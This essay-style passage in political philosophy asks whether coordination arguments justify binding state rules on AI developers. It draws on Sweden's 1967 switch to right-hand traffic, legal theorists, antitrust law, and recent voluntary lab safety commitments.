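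This definition excludes the AI race, even if the race is an assurance problem, which is the more hopeful description of it. When two developers race in an assurance problem, each would be better off if the other slowed down, so racing is not a coordination equilibrium. The only one is for both to go carefully. Careful testing would not be a convention in Lewis's sense even if every company did it and wanted the others to do it too, because no other arrangement would have served them in the same way. A shared format for incident reports could be a convention.

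### Sweden changes sides

Sweden drove on the left until 1967, although by 1963 every other country on the European mainland drove on the right. Swedish politicians had argued about changing for decades. In 1945 the upper house of parliament voted for it and the lower house voted against, mainly because of the cost. The government held an advisory referendum in October 1955, with turnout of about 53%. It reported to parliament that 82.9% had voted to stay on the left and 15.5% to move to the right, with 1.6% of ballots blank (Kungl. Maj:t, 1955), and it dropped the idea.

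Eight years later the government proposed the change anyway, without claiming that the right was the better side (Kungl. Maj:t, 1963). An earlier committee had found no technical reason to prefer either side, and the minister saw nothing in the accident statistics to change that conclusion. His main reason was that Sweden's neighbours drove on the right. Sweden had about 0.6 million cars in 1955 and 1.5 million in 1962, and the number of vehicles crossing its borders had roughly quadrupled between 1953 and 1962.

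An arbitrary rule can become a bad one when the group of people who need to coordinate gets bigger. In 1953, Sweden drove on the left and Norway on the right. The committee could link only 49 of Sweden's 32,706 road accidents that year to the mismatch. But of 154 accidents in Norway involving Swedish drivers, Norwegian insurers blamed 112 at least partly on the Swede's being unused to driving on the right. The committee treated such judgements with some caution, but the difference is very large. Keeping left worked well within Sweden, but it left Swedes poorly prepared to drive in Norway, and more people were crossing the border every year.

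Baldwin, an American transport official who visited Stockholm for the change to right-hand driving, reports in *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving* that the main parties agreed not to hold a second referendum and that parliament approved the change by almost six to one. Swedish drivers moved to the right at five in the morning on Sunday 3 September 1967.

Waiting had made Sweden's switch to driving on the right expensive. Estimates of the cost rose from 16 million kronor for a change in 1943 to 27 million for 1946, 215 million for 1959 and more than 600 million for 1967. Some of that was inflation, but the government's own estimate rose by about 100 million kronor between the mid-1950s and the early 1960s even at constant prices. Slightly more than half of the final sum went on converting buses, trams and other vehicles. Swedish buses had their doors on the left, which would have opened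 into the middle of the road after the switch. Workers also put up or replaced some 220,000 road signs. Either side would have suited a country with no buses or signs equally well, but by the 1960s Sweden had a great deal of equipment designed for driving on the left.

Long notice can reduce such costs, because vehicles wear out anyway and their owners can replace them with ones that suit the new rule. In Hansard (1963), the British transport minister tentatively estimated that the same change in Britain would cost £200 million with five years' warning, £100 million with ten and £35 million with fifteen. Countries would also build up software, trained staff and old records around a format for reporting AI incidents, so they would do better to agree on one before each has built its own system, even if they have no strong views about which format is best.

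The people who had voted to stay on the left kept to the right like everyone else. But a survey for the official commission found that the average driver had slipped back to the left at least once, and many pedestrians looked the wrong way before stepping off the kerb. These people had forgotten the rule and had nothing to gain by breaking it, so they needed reminders. Nearly 150,000 volunteers stood at pedestrian crossings to help.

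In the first two months after Sweden switched to driving on the right, fatal accidents were well below the usual rate for the season. Popular Science reports 1,077 road deaths in 1967, compared with 1,313 in 1965. But the government had also cut speed limits, so the figures do not show that driving on the right was safer. Nearly two months after the change, 57% of Swedes approved of it and 20% opposed it, though Baldwin wondered whether those who approved were only accepting the inevitable.

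### Four traffic rules and their AI counterparts

On the same morning, Sweden reversed its priority rule at junctions and lowered its speed limits. Drivers have quite different reasons for following these two rules and different temptations to break them. The table pairs each rule, and the ban on drunk driving, with a possible rule for AI developers.

| Traffic rule | AI counterpart | Does anyone gain by breaking it? | Is its content arbitrary? |
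|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the road | A common format for incident reports | Almost never | Yes, until people have built things around it |
| Priority at junctions | Whose testing method becomes standard | Sometimes | Yes on the road, only partly for testing |
| Speed limit | Minimum testing before release | Often | Only within a range |
| Ban on drunk driving | Ban on releasing a model that gives serious help with weapons | Yes | No, apart from the exact threshold |

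A common format for incident reports, the earlier example of a pure coordination problem, is the closest match to choosing a side of the road. The match is imperfect because a bad format can leave out something important, such as near misses, while either side of the road works equally well. A common format also settles only how to report. A company may gain a lot by keeping quiet about an embarrassing incident whatever the format, just as a driver may be tempted to flee the scene of an accident whichever side people drive on.

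At junctions, drivers' interests conflict a little. Each would like to go first, but both would rather wait than crash. Before the change, Swedish drivers gave way to vehicles on their left, and afterwards to vehicles on their right. A driver who expects the other to go is better off stopping, so the rule needs little enforcement. But a driver who expects the other to brake can save a few seconds by pushing in. The Swedish authorities announced they would apply the new priority rule much more strictly than the old one, which suggests that drivers had not always followed the old rule.

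Whether drivers must give way to the right or to the left is arbitrary, and over a year either rule treats them about equally, since everyone approaches some junctions from each side. A standard testing method does not treat companies equally in this way. If regulators adopt one company's method for measuring whether a model deceives its users, that company already has the software and staff, while its rivals have to pay to catch up. Methods also differ in quality, and one may catch dangerous behaviour that another misses. Once customers and regulators accept only the standard method, a company gains little by using a different one, but before the standard is set, it has a strong incentive to push for one that its own models pass easily.

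Speed limits are more tempting to break. A driver in a hurry gets home sooner by speeding even if everyone else obeys the limit, and orderly traffic may make speeding safer for that driver. Similarly, if a law requires two months of testing and a company releases its model after one, it gains a month of sales over the rivals who obeyed. Some drivers speed only because the cars around them do, like managers who would wait if their rivals waited. For them, a well-known limit that most people respect is nearly enough. Others speed whenever they think they can get away with it, and it takes cameras and fines to slow them down.

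A speed limit is arbitrary only within a range. Sweden set its general limit outside towns at 60 kilometres an hour for two days, then 70, and had raised it to 80 by the end of October. The authorities had said they would keep the lower limits for as long as the accident figures required. Accident figures can show that 150 is too fast, but not that 80 is right and 79 is wrong. Testers could likewise explain why a week is too short to test a powerful model, but they would still have to pick an exact number of weeks from a range of reasonable ones.

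The ban on drunk driving hardly involves coordination, because a drunk driver is dangerous even if every other driver is sober. Driving drunk was wrong before it was illegal, and a driver can gain by breaking the ban, for example by saving a taxi fare. A ban on releasing a model that gives serious help with weapons is similar. A company might profit from releasing the model, and one release could do enormous harm even if every other company held back. Lawmakers would have some discretion over what counts as serious help, as they do over the legal alcohol limit, but the opposite rule would clearly not do as well.

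Other companies' conduct can affect how much danger a release adds. A second drunk driver adds a second danger, but if one company has already released a model that anyone can download and use to build a weapon, a second such release may add little. A company could then argue that its own restraint is pointless unless others hold back too, which brings back part of the coordination problem. This argument would not excuse the first company to release such a model.

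### Green's dilemma

The differences between these rules help explain an objection to theories that base the authority of law on coordination. The legal philosopher Leslie Green criticised such theories in *Law, Co-ordination, and the Common Good* (1983), and his critique suggests a dilemma for anyone who uses the rule about which side of the road to drive on to justify legal commands.

If coordinating AI development is like choosing which side of the road to drive on, then once one solution stands out and everyone expects it, nobody has a motive to do anything else. A public signal is enough in that case. A newspaper or a motoring club could announce which side to use, and as long as people believed that everyone would follow the announcement, a command backed by penalties would add nothing. If some people would gain by breaking the rule, penalties have a purpose, but the problem is no longer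 like choosing a side of the road, and the ease with which drivers coordinate proves nothing about it.

An advocate of AI regulation could easily start from a rule that every driver is glad to have and mistakenly conclude that a state may fine AI companies or block their releases. The driving example is persuasive because nobody wants to break the rule, but fines are useful only when somebody wants to break one.

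Sweden shows that a change may in practice need both a signal and a command. If a motoring club had announced the change for September and a newspaper had announced it for October, the conflicting signals would have been worse than none. A parliament is better placed to settle the date because people already treat its announcements as final. The government also needed compulsion to fund the change, because motorists would benefit from a safe change whether they paid or not. It raised most of the money through a special tax on vehicles, though several motoring organisations had wanted the money to come from the general budget.

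Drivers can sometimes gain by breaking even the rule about which side of the road to use, for example by crossing into the oncoming lane before a blind bend to pass a slow lorry. Sweden introduced a ban on crossing certain solid lines on the day it switched to driving on the right.

These complications don't refute the dilemma. The tax and the solid lines needed penalties because people could gain by ignoring them, whereas keeping to the right on an ordinary stretch of road needed hardly any.

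### Finnis's wider idea of coordination

The legal philosopher John Finnis accepts most of this in *The Authority of Law in the Predicament of Contemporary Social Theory* (1985), but denies that it damages his own view that political authority is best explained as a source of solutions to coordination problems. He agrees that the game theorists' version "takes things too easily" to explain law, because it assumes that each player can rank all the outcomes and that everyone prefers the chosen solution to having none. In such a game, breaking the rule would be more irrational than wrong. Real people care about fairness, long-term security and immediate profit, and have no single scale for comparing them, so some may refuse to cooperate even when cooperation would benefit them.

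Finnis uses the term more widely. For him, people face a coordination problem if acting together would bring many of them significant benefits that they could not in practice get otherwise. They must share enough of an interest to find some joint scheme attractive, and the difficulty must lie in choosing a scheme in a way that gets it carried out. His example is a river that people could keep clean, use as a sewer or manage in various ways in between. If four schemes each have the support of a quarter of the population and people follow only the one they support, none brings much benefit. Almost everyone has to follow the same scheme, although most people would have chosen a different one. He thinks that ultimately only unanimity or authority can bring this about.

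On this account, Green's critique does not apply to Finnis, because it concerns the game theorists' idea of coordination and Finnis was using a different one. Finnis defended the distinction again in *Law as Co-ordination* (1989).

Minimum testing fits the wider idea quite well. Suppose developers are evenly divided between tests by their own staff, tests by outsiders, a fixed waiting period and compulsory insurance. A company that follows its preferred scheme alone gets little protection from other companies' mistakes. Most developers might prefer any of the four schemes, applied to everyone, to the present race, but they won't agree on which one, so somebody has to choose.

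Finnis is right that he never claimed law works like the side of the road, so the dilemma does not refute him. But his wider definition gives up what made the driving example so persuasive, which is that each driver's own safety is a reason to obey once the island's council has chosen a side. A company that wanted a different testing scheme from the one the legislature picked may still do better by cheating. Finnis argues that fairness requires people who benefit from others' obedience to the law to accept its burdens as well. That may be a good argument, but it is a moral one and needs a separate defence. His definition also requires enough shared interest to make some joint scheme attractive, and a company that thinks the danger is exaggerated may deny having any such interest.

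The driving comparison holds mainly because it shows the value of making a choice that everyone can see. A speed limit needs one number and a testing rule needs one minimum period, even though the evidence leaves several options open. Even without fines, a published minimum helps a company that would test for two months if its rivals did, because it gives the company a better idea of what they will do. It also helps anyone who wants to penalise careless developers. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) models a legal order that relies entirely on decentralised enforcement. If customers and insurers enforced a testing rule this way, they would need to agree on what counted as breaking it.

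A company that would release early while its rivals waited is like a driver who speeds, not like one choosing which side of the road to drive on. The other companies may not need a state to set the minimum testing period. An industry body could also publish one, provided that companies believed their rivals would follow it.

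## Whether developers could solve the problem without a state

People solve many coordination problems without a government. In a 2021 review of research on collective action and AI, Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum sorted the possible solutions into government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the people involved. For AI developers, market solutions would include contracts between rivals, private safety standards and insurance. Self-organisation would include unplanned customs and communities that write and enforce their own rules. If any of these could restrain developers nearly as well as a binding rule, a state would have much less reason to impose one.

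### Customs and communities

A few practices have spread among AI developers in much the way that Hume's two rowers find a common rhythm without discussing it. Most leading companies publish a report, usually called a system card or model card, with each major model, describing how they tested it and what went wrong. They started before any law required it. Readers came to expect these reports, and politicians and researchers complained when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 several weeks before its report.

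A custom like this can spread because it costs little to copy and everyone can see who hasn't copied it. Waiting two months to release a model is expensive and much harder for outsiders to check. A company that imitates a careful rival before the others do may lose customers, so the custom can die out before enough companies follow it to protect anyone.

Communities can do better by deliberately making rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described about a hundred fishers in Alanya, on the Turkish coast, who used to fight over the best fishing spots. In the 1970s they began drawing lots for the spots each September. Each boat then moved to the next spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. The system needed hardly any policing. A fisher who took someone else's spot would meet its rightful user there that morning, and the others would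 support the rightful user because they wanted their own turns respected.

There are even fewer frontier developers than fishers in Alanya, which should make it easier for them to negotiate. But a training run is harder to see than a boat in the wrong place. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that, from outside, a data centre where a model is training its successor looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes. The article also notes that the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance.

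Alanya's fishers also kept a list of who was allowed to fish, but nobody can keep such a list of who may develop AI. If the leading American companies slowed down together, the companies behind them could catch up. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* puts Chinese laboratories only months behind.

Finally, a fisher who steals a spot gains only one day's catch, but an AI developer that cheats could gain much more. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the immediate gain from cheating was two points, and cheating was a mistake for a developer that expected more than one further round. If the gain were 20 points, cheating would be a mistake only for a developer that expected more than ten. A company that thinks one breakthrough will settle the race may not expect any further rounds.

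Developers have so far cooperated in ways that required little sacrifice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that supports safety research. In March 2025 the Forum announced an agreement to share information between companies, but Felstead (2025) found very few public details about how the sharing works in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's models that year, but only on models that were already public, which Felstead counts as a possible weakness. Neither company had to delay anything, and the tests did not show either one what the other was training.

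### Contracts, standards and insurance

Appeals for restraint have achieved little on their own. No laboratory paused after the 2023 open letter, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. A contract could provide that confidence if each developer's promise to pause took effect only once every named rival had signed, so that no developer would risk pausing alone.

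In an assurance problem, a contract among developers might be nearly enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer would sign and then cheat, so the contract would also have to require a deposit from each developer, which it would lose if an inspector caught it cheating. The deposit would have to be as large as the fine that would deter cheating in the same game. In principle, a private contract could do much of what a regulator does.

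*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out a detailed scheme for developers to pause work together. Testers check each new model for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and the other developers stop work on similar models. They investigate the danger, add safeguards and resume only when the models meet certain safety thresholds. In the first three versions of the scheme, developers might do this under public pressure alone, sign a contract with one another, or each hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any company's model fails. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pauses.

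A contract binds only the companies that sign it. If five developers pause and a sixth does not, the sixth can win the customers the others give up, so a stricter contract makes it more profitable to stay out. Developers could avoid this by making the contract void unless all six sign, but then any one of them could veto it. The contract also would not bind a company that started up a year later.

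A private agreement among developers also needs someone to enforce its penalties. A bank could hold deposits that companies would forfeit for cheating, but a company that disputed the inspector's findings would probably go to court, and states run the courts. So even a private contract relies on a state, though it requires much less state involvement than regulation would.

Private standards can work without a contract between rivals if customers or insurers insist on them. In the 1890s, American fire insurers backed the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. The insurers paid for fires caused by bad wiring, so they wanted to know which electrical goods were safe. Manufacturers wanted the laboratory's approval. Insurers could similarly refuse to cover an AI company that had not tested its models, or charge it more.

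But insurers could price fire risk because fires were common, and could pay claims because most fires were small. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage, for an expected harm of $5 billion. If the company would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion, its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion, and it has no financial reason to buy more than $50 billion of coverage. Even an insurer that knew the exact risk would charge for only about a tenth of the expected harm. A legislature could require companies to buy more coverage, but then the solution would depend on the state.

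### What developers have promised

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk by the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Several of the leading developers published their frameworks on time, while Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft. Outsiders could check whether a company had published a framework, but it was much harder to check whether it was keeping its promise to stop, because each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether its models had reached them.

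Anthropic made a promise of this kind in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, pledging to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, and a decision to pause now depends on whether it has a significant lead over its competitors.

The change is important evidence for the view that voluntary promises fail under competitive pressure, because Anthropic had made caution central to its reputation. If every developer adopted the new policy, only a company with a comfortable lead would ever pause. No company would pause in a close race, which is when developers take the least care in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model.

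Anthropic had a reason beyond profit. Felstead reports that, in an essay published a few months later, the company argued that pausing alone would mostly change who was in front. It also wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. A company in an assurance problem would say this, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma might say it too.

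OpenAI's charter contains a much older conditional promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead objects that the charter doesn't define such a project or what counts as "close", so there are no fixed criteria for OpenAI even to change.

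Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, contains a more definite plan. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or other dangerous behaviour. He considers current models extremely valuable for that research, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well.

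His first step is for each frontier company to bring in outside evaluators and give them the kind of access its employees have. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

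Anthropic committed to the first step, admitting evaluators with employee-level access, without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. This could greatly improve visibility, because people whom rivals trust would see inside companies that rivals cannot enter. But it would help only if the evaluators could tell outsiders what they found, and it would not address newcomers or make winning the race less valuable.

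In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The American Conservative's hostile article *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* claims that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to be one of them. If that is right, Accenture has a strong financial reason to keep Anthropic happy. There is much less public evidence that OpenAI has carried out its own promise.

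The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covered more companies but committed them to less. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the one-page document on 29 September. It is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all this.

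None of these promises limits how fast a company may develop AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that the accord has no common auditor or single testing method, so each company can choose its own examiner. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though she has an interest in the answer because her own firm sells such assurance services.

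On 3 December, nine weeks after the signing, officials and the six companies met to set dates. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the month. They also committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have the board committees meet by the same day. In early December it was too early to say whether the companies would meet these dates.

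The companies made these promises under the threat of government action, so the promises don't show what companies would do without a state. Fortune (2026) reports that the Trump administration restricted several powerful models in the two months before the employees' letter in July. Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another model. Companies that expect such restrictions have an extra reason to look responsible, and they might have promised less without that threat.

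Some people close to the problem still hope that laboratories will cooperate. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who signed the employees' letter, would prefer the laboratories to design pacing mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in, according to The Decoder. The legislators who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws evidently did not think those laws were enough. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged laboratories to work together and described coordinated pacing as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

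### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

A state's own competition law may be one reason that voluntary coordination has achieved so little. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Judges assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, but they condemn a few kinds without considering the reasons for them. Agreements to restrict output are usually among these, and a joint pause could look very much like one, because rivals would be agreeing to stop developing and selling products.

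Felstead applies this to the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. A company that pauses by itself runs little risk of violating competition law because it has made no agreement, while companies that sign a pausing contract run a considerable risk. Hiring a common auditor is easier to defend, especially if the tests are objective, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. If the law required the pause, companies would not violate competition law by pausing.

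Felstead also notes that firm commitments, a duty to notify rivals, inspections and penalties for cheating might make a pause hold, but they would help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an illegal agreement.

A court might not accept safety as an excuse. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI developers, since the people at risk are mostly not their customers. But a company would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. Private parties and state governments can sue even if federal officials have no objection, and the antitrust suit mentioned earlier already accuses four companies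 of illegally agreeing to slow down.

Other lawyers think this worry is exaggerated. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and that existing doctrine protects them. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, thinks the laboratories made trouble for themselves by talking about slowing down. In his view, if they had talked about writing safety protocols together, slower releases would have been a side effect. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, as saying that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption.

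They may disagree less than it seems, because safety cooperation covers very different activities. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk about it, as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported. Federal agencies said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, but according to Mondaq, this statement does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. Developers can probably warn each other about a dangerous flaw today, but it is much less clear whether they can agree that nobody will release a model before March.

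Competition law also guards against agreements that discourage companies from doing more than the minimum. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined a group of carmakers about a billion dollars because they had worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. If AI developers agreed on two months of testing, a company that would have tested for four could similarly use the agreement as an excuse to stop at two.

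Officials have also suspected the leading companies of seeking protection from new competitors. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, but *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had sought a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules behind a waiver.

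The agencies have left companies with little guidance. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026. They had issued no replacement by July, according to *The "Safety" Cartel*. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether an agreement to slow down needed special protection.

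A state could remove much of this antitrust uncertainty without ordering anyone to slow down. Felstead proposed in Lawfare in March that the antitrust agencies state in guidance that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The Justice Department can already review a specific plan before companies carry it out. Congress could also pass a wider exemption. Existing ones, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, give only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

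The most useful voluntary agreements between developers may be illegal, so nobody can say how well such agreements would work. This weakens the argument for binding rules. If Congress permitted a contract to pause development and courts enforced it, the willing developers might achieve a lot by themselves. The state would still have to define what they could agree on, or they might use the exemption to divide up customers. It would also have to decide what to do about developers that would not join, such as Meta, whose chief executive rejects a coordinated slowdown, or a newcomer that saw a chance to overtake everyone.

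### Whether well-meaning developers would need a government

So far, the difficulty has been that companies might cheat, or stay out to profit. James Madison wrote in 1788 that if men were angels, no government would be necessary, which suggests that better people could run AI companies without government. The philosopher Gregory Kavka disagreed in *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government* (1995).

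Kavka's morally perfect people always try to work out what is right and then do it. But they do not know everything, so they can draw different factual conclusions from the same evidence. They can also disagree about which values matter most. Since they all care about doing right, each may feel obliged to resist what the others are doing. They can even face a prisoner's dilemma, if their moral aims give each of them reason not to cooperate whatever the others do. They would therefore need someone with the power to settle their disputes and enforce the decisions.

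Two AI developers with no interest in money could still disagree about when to release a model. One might think that AI will soon cure major diseases and that every month of delay means thousands more deaths. The other might think that a month of extra testing could prevent a far greater disaster. Both concerns are serious, and Amodei holds versions of both. He writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure just a few years later. If the developers estimate the risks differently, one will release its model and the other will think this is terribly wrong, even though both are honest.

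Something like this may already be happening. Felstead suggests that each laboratory might believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. If several laboratories reason this way, they will race even though each means well, and at most one of them can be right that it is the most careful.

Sceptics about the state, such as the philosopher Michael Huemer, answer that people who disagree can hire a private arbitrator, as companies often do. The two developers could choose a panel of experts in advance, promise to accept its ruling on how long to test, and pay deposits that they would lose if they broke the promise. Morally perfect people take their promises seriously, so they would usually obey the panel even when they thought it was wrong. If so, Kavka has shown that they need a way to settle disputes, but not that they need a government.

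Industry arbitration could probably settle many disputes about testing methods or incident reports, but it is a less convincing solution when the stakes are very high. A developer who sincerely believed that an arbitration panel's ruling would cost thousands of lives might decide that breaking their promise to follow it was the lesser wrong. Developers would also have to agree on who should sit on the panel, and those who disagree about the dangers of AI are likely to disagree about who is competent to judge them.

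Most of the people harmed by a bad ruling would have no say in choosing the arbitration panel. An arbitrator also has no authority over a developer that never agreed to arbitration, perhaps because it honestly thinks the danger is exaggerated.

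## Whether coordination justifies force against an unwilling developer

Suppose Congress requires two months of outside testing before any powerful new model goes on sale, and one company refuses. It never agreed to the rule and thinks the danger is imaginary. May the government fine the company or shut down its servers? That depends on whether the government has the liberty to rule, not on whether the company has a duty to wait.

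### Rescue without permission

Functionalist theories justify a state by the urgent tasks that only a state can perform. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, functionalists hold that some ends matter so much that a state may pursue them by force against people who never consented. They disagree about which ends qualify, but candidates include protection from violence and disorder, democratic government and a minimally just system of cooperation. They also worry that if consent were necessary, a few people could block a just state on a whim, or enjoy its benefits while refusing to share the burdens.

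Christopher Wellman argued in 1996 that a state may coerce the people in its territory if nothing else would rescue everyone there from the dangers of life without a state. He used an analogy in which Beth will die unless she reaches a hospital soon, and Alice can get her there in time only by taking Carolyn's car. Wellman thinks Alice may take the car without Carolyn's permission.

- The benefit is vital. Alice could not take the car to get Beth to a concert.
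- Nobody can obtain the benefit in another way. If an ambulance is waiting outside, Alice has to leave the car alone.
- The cost to the person coerced is reasonable. Alice could not take the car if Carolyn needed it to get her own child to the hospital.

Carolyn doesn't have to gain anything from the rescue, or even believe that Beth is ill. In the same way, the danger to other people is a reason to use force on a company that does not want restraint. The coordination argument did not provide such a reason.

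But then the case for force may have little to do with coordination. A company about to release a model that could cause a disaster is like a driver speeding towards Beth. The state may stop that driver even if all the others are careful. A company whose own models are safe, but whose pace pushes its rivals to skip their tests, is more like Carolyn. Slowing it down helps only by changing what the rivals do, so the case for force does depend on the coordination problem. That case is also weaker, because the rivals could test their models properly.

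### Rights that good results do not override

Robert Nozick and A. John Simmons think functionalists allow far too much. On their view, people's rights are side constraints, meaning limits on what anyone may do to a person, however much good would come of it. Only that person's consent can lift these limits.

Simmons imagines a state that annexes part of a neighbouring country against the inhabitants' will and then governs it well. Most readers feel that the state is still not justified in ruling these people. Simmons concludes that good results are not enough and that the state also needs their consent.

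Functionalists can reply that this feeling comes from knowing that annexing states usually treat the inhabitants unjustly and often cause more violence. Such annexations would fail a functionalist test as well. Anna Stilz takes a position in between. She does not require consent, but thinks political institutions must in some way reflect the judgements and priorities of the people who live under them. She would still let a state override those who refuse to accept the requirements of basic justice.

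The annexation example is a stronger objection to imposing a new government than to a new regulation from an existing one. Congress already governs American developers, and a testing requirement would not change that. Side constraints are a more serious obstacle, but they also protect the public. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick himself accepted that people may prohibit activities that risk serious harm to others, as long as they compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. On his theory, a state might be allowed to delay a risky release but owe the company compensation for the delay.

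A company might also say that its chips and models are its property. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *On the Problematic Political Authority of Property Rights* points out that property claims also bind people who never agreed to them. Its example is Sarah, who is desperately poor through no fault of her own and never consented to the rules under which John and Reba grew rich. If nobody may use force without consent, John and Reba may not use it to keep Sarah away from their wealth. So a developer that expects the police to remove intruders from its data centre can't object to all force used without consent. It needs another argument for why force may protect its property but not the public.

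### The lifeboat

Even some opponents of political authority would permit force in an emergency. Huemer (2025) argues in *An Introduction to the Problem of Authority* that no state has authority. Yet he accepts that if a lifeboat is taking on water and too few passengers will bail, someone with a gun may order the others to do it. According to Econlib, he follows ordinary moral principles unless there is a strong reason to depart from them, rather than adding up costs and benefits or treating moral rules as absolute.

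The permission to use force is narrow. The armed passenger may threaten people only if she can't persuade them to bail, and she may use only as much force as it takes to save the boat. Saving it doesn't entitle her to take money from some passengers and give it to others, or to tell them what to eat. Similarly, a state could enforce tests that catch dangerous faults, but the same emergency would not justify requiring a form that nobody reads or banning companies from hiring their rivals' engineers.

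Huemer thinks real political authority would require much more. The table compares the five conditions from his book, as listed on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, with what the lifeboat argument could justify for AI.

| Condition | What a state with authority could do | What preventing an AI disaster justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Command its citizens in general | Force only against developers who add to the danger |
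| Particularity | Command the people of its own territory | Force by anyone who can prevent the disaster |
| Content-independence | Enforce its rules even when they are mistaken | Force only for rules that work |
| Comprehensiveness | Regulate a huge range of activities | Force only over dangerous AI work |
| Supremacy | Overrule every other human authority | Nothing of the kind |

The second row uncomfortably implies that if anyone may use force to prevent the disaster, an activist or a rival company could claim the right to sabotage a data centre. Huemer's limits rule out most such cases, because sabotage is not the least force available when a legislature and courts can act. Having only one enforcer is also more practical. Cato Unbound (2013), introducing a debate on Huemer's book, summarises Tom Palmer's point that rules coordinate people only if nearly everyone knows and follows them.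 Several self-appointed enforcers with different testing standards would therefore coordinate developers less well than one.

The third row may be too strict. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Natural Duties and Political Authority* changes the story so that the boat is sound but the passengers, who cannot swim, have to row it to shore. They will get nowhere by rowing in different directions, so somebody has to set a course. If Bob has that job and picks a route slightly longer than necessary, he still has the right to enforce it, because nobody is infallible. But he cannot order the passengers to dance for him, because that has nothing to do with reaching the shore.

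Developers need a common testing period, but nobody knows the ideal length. If a state could enforce only the ideal rule, it could not enforce any testing period at all. It therefore seems unavoidable to allow officials some room for honest error, though they should have much less when they want to close a company than when they want a report from it.

Nicole Hassoun, replying to Huemer in Cato Unbound's *Arguments vs. Wisdom in Political Philosophy*, argues that coordination problems are not the only collective action problems that can justify coercion. Her examples include climate change, which many people regard as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. She uses "coordination" in the narrow sense, and her examples would count as coordination problems in the wide sense. Her point matters for AI because it means force could still be justified if developers turn out to be in a prisoner's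 dilemma.

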